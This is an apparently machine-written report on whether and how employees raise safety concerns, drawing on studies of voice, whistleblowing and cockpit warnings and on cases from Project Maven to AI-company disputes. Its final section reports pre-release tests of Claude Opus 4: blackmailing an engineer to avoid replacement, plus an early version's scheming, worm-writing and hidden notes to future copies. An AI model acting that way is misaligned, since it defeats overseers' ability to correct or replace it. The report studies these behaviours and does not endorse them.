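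Women were more likely than men to tell senior colleagues about ethical issues and to feel that their employer valued their opinions. Compared with White respondents, Black respondents were more likely to feel that their employer valued their opinions, and both Black and South Asian respondents were more likely to say that their views had influenced the product. Some Irish doctors described the opposite, with women fearing that others would call them difficult and doctors from outside Europe thinking that nobody would listen. But Olson and colleagues recruited in two rounds, the second aimed at under-represented groups, and ended up with 62 White men from richer countries and 61 Black women from poorer ones. Gender, race and region overlapped so heavily that we can't tell from the survey which of them mattered, or whether the differences came from the kinds of companies these people worked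 for.

Most of the detailed complaints were about familiar problems that already have established rules, such as privacy and access for disabled people. Unexpected behaviour by a model is a less familiar subject for a complaint.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, studied concerns that software engineers had identified for themselves, using 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents. Participants included people at non-profits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry. Insecure personal circumstances and their organisations' incentives made it hard for engineers to resolve their concerns, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not. Widder (2022), in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, told engineers that they could "vote with our feet", because they were in such demand that they could change jobs easily. These accounts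 are compatible, since an engineer may be free to leave but unable to change the product.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes the concerns of Widder's engineers as mostly about how other people would use the technology, over which the engineers had limited influence. Staff who train a frontier model can do somewhat more when the model itself alarms them, because they can retrain it, but they may have no more say than Widder's engineers over whether to release it.

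Some employees keep quiet because they have no concern to raise. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that the developers had some authority to intervene but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. Others recognise the problem too late. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 developers surveyed in 2024 regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

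### When everybody thinks they are alone

In what psychologists call "pluralistic ignorance", most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly believe that the others hold a different one. Worried engineers who see only colleagues who seem calm may each conclude that their own worry is eccentric and act calm too. Managers can make the same mistake if they take silence for consensus, as Morrison and Milliken warn they may.

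Sociologists' threshold models show how much can depend on one person. Suppose eight members of a twelve-person team privately want to delay a release. The boldest will object alone, the next will object once one colleague has, the next once two have, and so on up to the most timid, who will object only after seven others have. If all eight attend the meeting, all eight object. If the second-boldest has resigned, the boldest objects alone and the other six say nothing, so the manager hears one objection instead of eight, even though the team's opinions are almost the same.

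Suppose instead that these six care only about how many colleagues agree with them, and have been judging that number by how many object openly. From an anonymous poll, each would learn that six others wanted a delay. That would be enough for all but the most timid to speak up, so five more people would object although nobody had changed their mind about the model. This kind of change can be quick because nobody has to be persuaded. An open letter with a visible count of signatures, such as *Pacing the Frontier*, could have a similar effect.

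A poll can't help if the worried people really are few, and it may discourage them further. It also won't help much if staff already know that they agree. Morrison and Milliken compare organisational silence to employees who discuss their chief executive's nakedness behind closed doors but praise his taste in public. Those employees know one another's opinions but are still afraid of the boss. They might gain from acting together, since it is harder to punish a hundred people than one. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) catalogues 150 documented collective actions by technology workers and examines several successful campaigns. The number shows that such action is common enough to study, but not how often it works.

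### What happens to people who report?

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. It describes retaliation that includes dismissal, demotion, worse working conditions, and attacks on the whistleblower's character by members of the public. Features of the workplace seemed to predict retaliation better than features of the whistleblower or the wrongdoing. If that is right, employees can probably judge the danger better from how the company has treated earlier whistleblowers than from their own characteristics.

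The analysis also found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to people's intention to report than to actual reporting. So a factor that makes people more likely to say they would blow the whistle may have much less effect on whether they do. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) notes that researchers have long doubted whether hypothetical decisions and student samples predict real whistleblowing, but had done little to test this since 2005. For the same reason, promises by AI staff to go public if things got bad enough may be a poor guide to what they would do.

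The risk of retaliation is also difficult to estimate from known cases. A company that frightened everyone into silence would have no record of retaliation, because it would have no whistleblowers to punish. Employees who do report may be unusually stubborn or well protected.

This research mostly concerns wrongdoing. The usual definition covers "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices", according to the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada's *The Sound of Silence*, and legal protection often depends on a similar definition. But a model may behave alarmingly without anyone having done wrong. Managers might find a report of such behaviour easier to accept than a complaint about a bad colleague, because it accuses nobody. They might also resent it more, because acting on it could delay the company's main product.

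### Which findings should carry over to AI companies?

Fear for their reputation probably keeps some AI company staff quiet, as it does people in other fields. The 40 employees in Milliken and colleagues' study, many of them in finance and consulting and all of them taking part-time management degrees, had better prospects than most workers, yet worried about what people would think of them. Irish doctors said their profession was small, and the consultants they complained about would later write their references or interview them. Few companies train frontier models, and researchers move between them, so a reputation for being difficult could follow someone to their next job.

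People also seem to find it easier to report a fact than to challenge a decision. Several of the doctors who kept quiet about their working conditions said they would speak up for a patient. In the study by Milliken and colleagues, most of those who spoke selectively could discuss particular tasks but not wider organisational problems. A safety researcher whose job is to find failures will probably report that a model cheated on a test, but may still hesitate to say that the company shouldn't release it. A company could therefore keep excellent incident records and still know little about what its staff think of the launch.

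Fear of unemployment should matter less to researchers whom rivals want to hire. But these researchers can also leave instead of speaking up, because changing jobs may be less trouble than arguing. Less secure AI staff, such as those on visas or short contracts, may be afraid to seem difficult, as were doctors in Ireland who had to renew their work permits every six months.

The largest gap in this research is the effect of equity. Unvested shares raise *C* far above what a nurse or an ordinary developer faces, and a delayed release may cost shareholders money even if nobody retaliates. If this matters much, staff should become more outspoken once their shares have vested or they can sell some. But people can put money first without a fortune at stake. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates and found that most ranked pay, location and workplace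 culture above ethical issues when looking for work. Some justified applying to companies they disapproved of by saying that unethical employers were unavoidable.

A similar sense of futility may be stronger in AI than elsewhere. A researcher who thinks a rival will build the same model anyway is in much the same position as the Irish intern, since no manager at the company can solve the problem. Greater psychological safety would not help with that, and might only lead to franker conversations about why the company has to carry on.

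AI staff also lack anything as clear as a weight limit. Noort and colleagues give this question as an example of speaking up: "Did the instruction not state a maximum of 45 kg?" Asking that is easier than telling a stranger that they are about to get hurt. A written limit on what a model may do before release would give AI staff an equally simple question to ask, though nobody has tested whether they would ask it.

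## When employees speak up, does the organisation change?

Researchers know much more about why employees raise concerns than about what happens afterwards. In *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) count six reviews of research on speaking up about safety, but cite a search that found only 57 publications on how listeners respond. The best evidence on responses comes from cockpit recordings, company hotlines and shareholder lawsuits.

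### Warnings in the cockpit

Cockpit recorders keep at least the last half hour of a crew's conversation, so they capture what people said at the time rather than what they later remembered. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, collected transcripts of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018 and coded 14,128 remarks by captains, first officers and flight engineers. Somebody raised a danger in 170 of the accidents. In the plank experiments, about half of the worried participants said nothing, so people may speak up more when they fear for their own lives. But the two figures measure different things, because a crew that mentioned one danger may have kept quiet about others.

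The researchers also scored how colleagues responded within the next three remarks: 2 for immediate action, 1 for agreement, 0 for ignoring the warning and −1 for disagreement. The average score was 0.89. Nearly every crew voiced a danger, but only about half (82) responded well to every warning, and 33 responded poorly at least twice. Colleagues responded better to captains than to junior crew. Crews that listened poorly also raised fewer dangers, though this explained only 4 per cent of the variation between accidents.

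On Kalitta 808, a cargo flight that crashed in Cuba in 1993, the flight engineer twice warned that the plane was losing speed while the captain was looking for a strobe light near the runway. When his colleagues called out a stall warning, the captain told them to back off. Other crews crashed even though they listened to the warning. A US Air Force co-pilot remarked on the number of birds and the captain agreed, but they reacted too late. Some of the 170 warnings that Noort and colleagues counted can't have helped at all, such as a first officer's remark that his plane could no longer reach any airport.

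The recordings can't show how many accidents warnings prevented, because they don't include flights that landed safely. There were 85 accidents with a warning for each one without. That could happen if warnings make no difference to the chance of a crash and crews speak up in about 85 dangerous situations for every one in which they stay silent. It could also happen if a warning makes a crash ten times less likely and crews speak up in about 850 dangerous situations for every one in which they stay silent.

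*Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) compared 412 aviation incidents of varying severity. When listeners responded well, crews were more likely to regain an accurate picture of what was happening, and outcomes were less severe. This is better evidence that listening helps, although severe emergencies may make listening harder.

People can listen well without doing what the speaker asks. Pandolfo and colleagues studied 45 crashes and near misses in detail and found that good listeners either acted on a warning or tried to work out what it meant. Poor listeners dismissed it or only appeared to consider it. Some warnings were mistaken, as when an air traffic controller told the wrong plane to descend. By the same standard, an AI company that investigates a researcher's finding and then declines to delay a release may have listened well, even if the researcher remains unhappy.

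### Do companies that receive more complaints do better?

Many large companies pay an outside firm to run a phone or web service where staff can report problems to management. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million such reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and smaller government fines. The data came from NAVEX Global, a vendor whose customers include over half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

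The two researchers gave effect sizes from an earlier version, which covered just over 900 companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They measured how actively each company used its system, partly by the number of reports. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one busier than five in six, went with these differences:

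| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

A company that would otherwise have 50 pending lawsuits would have about two fewer the next year. This difference is modest, but it matters to a company that regularly pays large settlements.

Stubben and Welch argue that internal reports give managers a chance to fix problems before they reach court. Companies with more reports did not have more lawsuits, which they should have had if reports simply reflected more problems. But well-run companies might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Companies that used their reporting systems more tended to be more profitable, and those with weaker corporate governance used them less. Stubben and Welch also found no sign that active use led to more reports to regulators.

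These results give AI companies a reason not to treat a rise in internal safety reports as bad news. But most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment, theft and accounting, so the results are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a report that threatened its main product.

### Who brings a fraud into the open?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) investigated who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They selected the cases from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, excluding small companies and weak cases, and read about 800 news articles on each.

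Employees had revealed the fraud in 17 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for auditors, 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and 3 per cent for shareholders. Dyck and colleagues attribute this partly to employees coming across evidence in their normal work that outsiders would have to search for. Companies' share prices fell by an average of 20 per cent in the two days around the revelation, which puts pressure on managers that an internal memo does not.

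These figures don't measure how often internal complaints succeed. A fraud that managers quietly stopped after a complaint would probably never have led to a lawsuit. A failed complaint can also go uncounted when someone else later exposes the fraud. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, rather than Sherron Watkins, with exposing Enron. Watkins, the employee whom the media called the whistleblower, had warned Enron's chairman in the summer of 2001, a few months before the company went bankrupt.

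Money seemed to affect who came forward. In healthcare, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the US government. People who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers, and employees in the sample who won such cases received $46.7 million on average. Among cases where the employee's name was public, 82 per cent involved claims that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. An AI researcher who reported an alarming model would face similar risks but would rarely qualify for the reward, because the model's behaviour need not involve fraud.

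### What makes a manager act?

Ethan Burris, a management scholar, studied how managers respond to suggestions that challenge accepted practice and suggestions that defend it. The Institute for Public Relations summarises his three studies on its *Topic* page on upward communication. In data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, people who challenged accepted practice received worse performance ratings. This could be because weaker employees complain more, so Burris asked 45 business students and professionals to play the manager and respond to written examples. They rated challengers as less loyal, more threatening and worse at their jobs, and were less likely to accept their ideas. Teams of undergraduates running an imaginary bookshop chain showed the same pattern. The summary gives no effect sizes, and participants in the last two studies had little at stake.

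This may be partly because some suggestions are harder for managers to act on. A supportive suggestion usually has no downside for the manager, while a challenging one may mean extra work or admitting that the current policy was wrong. In an AI company, adding a monitor is easier than delaying a release, so staff who win many small changes may still have little influence over the decisions that worry them most.

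The speaker's standing also matters, as the better hearing for captains suggests, but a friendly relationship with the manager may not help. In a study described by the University of Notre Dame, researchers expected leaders to be more receptive to objections from employees they had strong relationships with, but found that they weren't. An AI researcher who gets on well with an executive may therefore not get a better hearing for an unwelcome warning.

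Evidence that a listener can quickly understand is harder to dismiss. In 2017 the crew of Air Canada 759 lined up to land on a taxiway in San Francisco where other planes were waiting. They told the controller they could see lights on the runway. He replied that it was clear, which was true of the runway they thought they were approaching. Then a pilot on the ground said over the radio, "He's on the taxiway!" The controller ordered the plane to climb away, and nobody was hurt. The second warning worked because it named the problem and came from someone who could see what the controller had missed. By contrast, errors in the Challenger engineers' charts gave managers something to attack.

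The pilot on the ground was also an ally, although the Air Canada crew hadn't sought one. Allies can confirm that a danger is real, and they make the person who raised it harder to ignore. The evidence for this comes mostly from individual cases, and none of these studies compared all four influences, so any ranking of them would be unreliable.

### Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage as part of choosing targets. That spring about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. Several employees resigned.

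In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Gizmodo reported that she called the backlash terrible for the company, which is unusually direct evidence that the protest influenced the decision. A week later, Google published its AI Principles. According to TechRadar, the company said it would not develop technology designed to cause harm or to enable surveillance that violated international norms. But Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, so the policy fell short of what the employees had asked for.

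The effect lasted for several years. The protest made Google wary of any project to help the US defence industry, according to Fortune (2026). In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. By the end of 2022 it had won a share of the successor contract, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge about weapons and surveillance. The protest did not stop Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors.

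### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on misinformation at Facebook, left in 2021 after copying tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She shared them with the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories in September, and complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had misled investors. In October she testified to a US Senate subcommittee. She wanted Congress to put the company under outside oversight and make it legally responsible for how its algorithms chose what people saw. She also favoured showing posts in chronological order.

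Haugen's disclosures are also evidence of how Facebook had responded to its own staff, because many of the documents recorded concerns that employees had already raised. Facebook's researchers had reported that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Others had warned that a 2018 change to the news feed, which favoured posts that people reacted to, was rewarding outrage.

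Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, denied that Facebook put profit before safety. The company said the Instagram research used small samples and that, for most of the problems it covered, more of the girls struggling with them thought the app helped than thought it hurt.

In late September, before Haugen had revealed her name, Instagram paused work on a version for children under 13. The Journal's stories probably contributed, but 44 state and territorial attorneys general had already asked the company in May to abandon the plan. Instagram later added reminders to take a break, tools for parents and an optional chronological feed. In 2024 it began making teenagers' accounts more private by default. Lawsuits and new laws may have prompted some of these changes.

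Facebook kept ranking posts by how people were likely to respond to them, which was central to its advertising business. That October, the New York Times reported that Facebook had also restricted which employees could read some internal discussions about safety. This made another disclosure harder and gave the remaining staff less chance to learn what their colleagues had found.

The documents remained useful outside the company, because Haugen had given investigators evidence that they would otherwise have had to demand in court. A group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram in November 2021, and in 2023 more than 40 states sued the company, by then renamed Meta, over harm to young users.

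### The 2026 letter on military AI

In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human control. Anthropic had insisted on the same limits in its negotiations with the Pentagon, which then designated the company a supply chain risk. The letter was an attempt to show worried employees that they were not alone. The signers thought the government was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, and they wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

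The letter had more than 500 signatures by 27 February, according to a social media post reproduced in International Business Times UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*, and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). Employees of the rival companies also filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

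OpenAI made that agreement while people were still signing the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told staff the government was willing to write the company's "red lines" into the contract, including bans on using its AI to power autonomous weapons or conduct domestic mass surveillance. Employees' opinions presumably mattered to him, since he explained these limits to them. But Anthropic's public refusal had already made the same limits a national issue, so the letter may have added little.

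Google's staff protested again when news leaked that the company was close to a deal covering classified work. Around 600 signed a second letter, and Google signed the contract the same day, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The contract contains similar restrictions on surveillance and weapons, but legal experts told the publication that the restrictions carry no legal weight because Google has no right to veto the government's operational decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI kept control of its own. The Next Web noted that Google can't see what people ask its models on the isolated networks the military uses for classified work.

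Neither company turned the Pentagon down. Both contracts contain limits, but Google's are hard to enforce, and it is unclear whether the employees' letters led to any of these limits.

### Why did one protest work better than another?

In 2018, Google could meet its employees' main demand at little cost by letting the Maven contract expire. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although the company hoped for much more. In 2026, refusing the Pentagon could have exposed Google to the treatment Anthropic had received. OpenAI and xAI had also agreed to classified work, so managers could argue that the Pentagon would get AI anyway.

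The earlier protest was also larger relative to the company. About 4,000 people signed in 2018, nearly 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 then employed by Google's parent company. The 600 who signed the second letter in 2026 were about 0.3 per cent of roughly 190,000 employees. This comparison is crude, because the company had hired many people with no connection to AI, but managers in 2018 had more reason to fear losing staff they needed.

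Haugen did not have a large group of colleagues behind her, but she had documents that outsiders could read. Facebook changed the features that were easiest to change and protected the ranking system that made money. Both this response and Google's behaviour fit the research on managers. AI staff who want an extra test or a short launch delay should be more likely to succeed than staff who want the company to stop training new models, however strong the second group's evidence is.

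Three cases can't establish this, especially when two involve the same company, and these cases aren't typical. Journalists report protests that involve thousands of people, resignations or leaked documents. They seldom hear about a concern that a manager fixed the same afternoon or that was dropped in a meeting. Stubben and Welch studied nearly two million internal reports, and the public heard about almost none of them. If an engineer at an AI company showed her manager a clear test result and got a release delayed by a week, outsiders would probably know only the release date.

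## What did AI companies do when their own models alarmed staff, from 2019 to 2025?

Four episodes between 2019 and 2025 are documented well enough to trace what happened after a model alarmed, or seemed to alarm, staff at an AI company. All four became international news, like the cases at Google and Facebook, so they are probably not typical.

### OpenAI and GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, and declined to publish it. It had trained the model on text from 8 million web pages and found that it could continue almost any opening passage in fluent prose, sometimes for more than a page. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of the model's attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

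The staff who worked on GPT-2 worried that people would misuse it, for example to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI therefore published a version about 8 per cent as large and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It expected that some other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first, to leave time to discuss the consequences.

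The seven people who signed the announcement included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic, so nobody had to persuade a reluctant manager. Senior staff could therefore delay a release because of harm a model might cause, before it had caused any. It is unclear whether junior staff could have done the same.

Many outsiders thought the alarm was overdone. The former OpenAI intern who wrote KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) was shocked by how well the model wrote, but also discussed accusations that the company was generating hype. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. The complaint was fair, because withholding the model also stopped other researchers from testing how dangerous it was. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding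 the model, arguing that AI research could only continue sustainably if developers considered how people might misuse what they released. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for publishing, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so.

In May OpenAI turned its decision into what it called a staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time, and in the meantime share the largest ones with selected partners to study. It published the full model in November. By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions.

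| Released in 2019 | Parameters (adjustable values in the model) | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step nearly doubled GPT-2's size but raised its score by only 0.19, which made OpenAI more willing to take it. Another group of partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that anybody was misusing it. OpenAI's tool for detecting GPT-2's writing caught about 95 per cent of it, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. If 1 in 100 articles came from GPT-2 and the tool misjudged 5 per cent of articles of either kind, it would correctly flag 95 out of 10,000 articles and wrongly flag 495. Only about one in six flagged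 articles would be by GPT-2.

The lack of observed misuse does not show whether the alarm was justified. The danger may have been small, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have happened where OpenAI couldn't see it. But the delay can't have achieved much after August, when other groups began publishing larger models, so it gained about six months at best.

It also cost OpenAI little, because the company had no language model on sale and GPT-2 was helping it to raise money. Microsoft executives had agreed to an initial investment, but Bill Gates held out for an AI research assistant that could read books and explain scientific ideas, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. GPT-2 came closest to what he wanted, so the researchers set out to train a larger model to win him over. Microsoft invested $1 billion that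 year.

Other developers copied the caution for a while. By August 2019, OpenAI could cite Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI as others that had held back large language models. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI reviewed its experience in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) and judged both staged release and partnerships worth repeating. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model, so that researchers wouldn't fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

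By 2023 staged release was one option among several. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stability AI, which planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion online before publishing the model itself, but somebody leaked the model after 12 days. OpenAI never published GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and sold access to it instead. Selling access let the company watch for misuse, but it also protected its business. Gradual release continued, but OpenAI did not repeat its promise to publish everything eventually.

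### Google, Blake Lemoine and LaMDA, 2022

Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer in Google's Responsible AI unit according to Ars Technica, came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a self-aware person. Cabral (2022), in *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine*, quoted him as saying that over six months LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" about what it wanted and what its rights were. He thought Google should ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, according to TechSpot's *Google has fired the AI engineer who said its chatbot is sentient*. He also contacted members of the government and introduced LaMDA to a lawyer, who he said had begun making filings on its behalf.

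Google put Lemoine on leave in June 2022 and dismissed him in July. The company called his claims "wholly unfounded", but said it dismissed him for persistently breaking its employment and data security policies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022). It said that ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns, as Fortune (2023) recounted, and that it had spent many months discussing them with him. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* also quoted Google's claim that it had put LaMDA through 11 separate reviews.

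These descriptions come from Google, but outside researchers also rejected Lemoine's claim. LaMDA had learned from dialogue, in which people constantly talk about what they want. A model trained on such text would probably produce sentences about its own wants whether or not it had any experiences, so those sentences are weak evidence either way. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Google had also fired, wrote that such systems model how people express intentions and don't develop intentions themselves.

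Google may have listened well by the standard Pandolfo and colleagues applied to cockpits, since it investigated Lemoine's warning before rejecting it. It is less clear what his colleagues learned from his dismissal. He had broken rules and embarrassed the company, and an employee with a better-founded worry might have found it hard to tell which of these he was fired for.

Lemoine did not change his mind. In 2023 he told Fortune that people should work out a relationship with AI comparable to the one between owners and their dogs. Nothing since has shown that he was right about LaMDA, but at least one company now investigates the question he raised. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which reports on tests run before release, includes an assessment of the model's welfare. Anthropic found that the model sometimes claimed to be conscious, and recorded this as one of its tendencies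 rather than as proof of consciousness.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman, 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It did not explain further. The nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business arm, which could take investors' money, and had a duty to put the organisation's mission first. Altman returned within five days. All but one of the directors who voted to remove him have since left the board, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

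On 22 November 2023, the press reported anonymous claims that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before it fired Sam Altman, warning of a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity. The reports linked the warning to a project called Q*, whose model could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. If the claims were true, staff alarm about a model contributed to the chief executive's firing. But the reporters had not seen the letter, and another anonymous source told The Verge that the board never received one and that research progress played no part in the firing.

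Most of the later evidence is against the Q* story. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff at the time that the board fired Sam Altman because of a breakdown in communication, not anything to do with safety. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that a law firm that investigated for the new board had also concluded that concerns about product safety and the pace of development were not the reason. Both accounts came from OpenAI, which wanted the matter closed.

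In 2026 the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever, a board member in 2023, said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had gathered evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*). His document ran to 52 pages. Another director, Helen Toner, said a pattern of behaviour, rather than any one action, had led to the firing (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). A third, Natasha McCauley, cited resistance to oversight, lies and the concerns of senior staff (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). When Musk's lawyer put such accusations to Altman, Altman mostly said he wasn't aware of them or asked to see the specific testimony (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

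The safety objections were about Altman's conduct, and there would have been reason to raise them even if the models had behaved perfectly. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reported that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Toner said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter.

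The witnesses may have misremembered events from more than two years earlier, and some had interests in the outcome. Murati and Sutskever both run rival companies, although Sutskever also holds OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). But their accounts agree with each other, and Sutskever wrote his document before the firing. A research advance may still have made some directors more anxious about who was in charge. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the case was about whether the company had betrayed its charitable mission, not whether the board had been right.

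### Why did nearly everyone sign the letter?

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). The signers included people who had complained about Altman, so the letter does not show that staff trusted him or thought the board's worries were foolish. Murati, the first to sign, testified that Altman created "chaos" among executives, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever signed days after voting to remove Altman. He called signing a "Hail Mary" and said he had felt that the company would otherwise be destroyed.

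Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, also signed. According to Sarkari Forms, she testified that she had feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

The board had also given staff little reason to take its side. Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, or the management team would quit. Ordinary employees hadn't seen the board's 52-page document, so they had to weigh an unexplained accusation against the immediate loss of their company. Many also expected to profit from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Once most colleagues had signed, not signing became conspicuous, so the later signatures are weaker evidence of private opinion than the early ones.

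The letter therefore shows that staff wanted OpenAI to survive and that nearly all of them were willing to say so in public, but not what they thought of its models. Its signatories got what they asked for faster than those of any other staff letter in this report, and the result was the defeat of a board whose purpose was to restrain the company. Toner thought that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that she was the one deciding it. In 2024 several well-known safety researchers resigned, and Campbell testified that OpenAI eliminated both of its long-term safety teams.

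### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4, 2025

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested the model as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs.

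The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement, so this figure does not estimate how the model behaves in ordinary use. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. It may also have suspected that the situation was invented, although a search of 414 other simulated conversations found only five in which it seemed to notice that the situation was not real.

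The strongest warning came from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found that an early version of Anthropic's model schemed more than any other model it had studied. The early version had tried to write self-spreading computer worms and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though probably not well enough to succeed. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version even inside the company.

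Anthropic called the increase in such behaviour since its previous model "highly concerning", but attributed most of it to a tendency to obey harmful instructions. When its staff told early versions to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, the models tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, staff found they had accidentally left a set of examples with harmful instructions out of the training data. They restored it, made several other changes, and reported that the behaviour had become very rare. In this case, alarming tests led Anthropic to change a model before its release. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version, and judged from its own similar tests that the problem had returned to roughly the level of other released models.

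Anthropic also asked employees to spend at least an hour exploring near-final versions of Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, and to report anything surprising. They filed over 100 formal reports, none of which raised a major new concern about the models' goals or honesty. Of the four cases, these reports come closest to a systematic record of what ordinary staff noticed, though they don't show whether staff wanted the release to go ahead. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was about as likely to misbehave as earlier models, and released it.

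Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because of concerns about weapons, not blackmail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to specific protections when its models reach certain capability thresholds. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models past it need protections that the company calls AI Safety Level 3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but could not rule it out.

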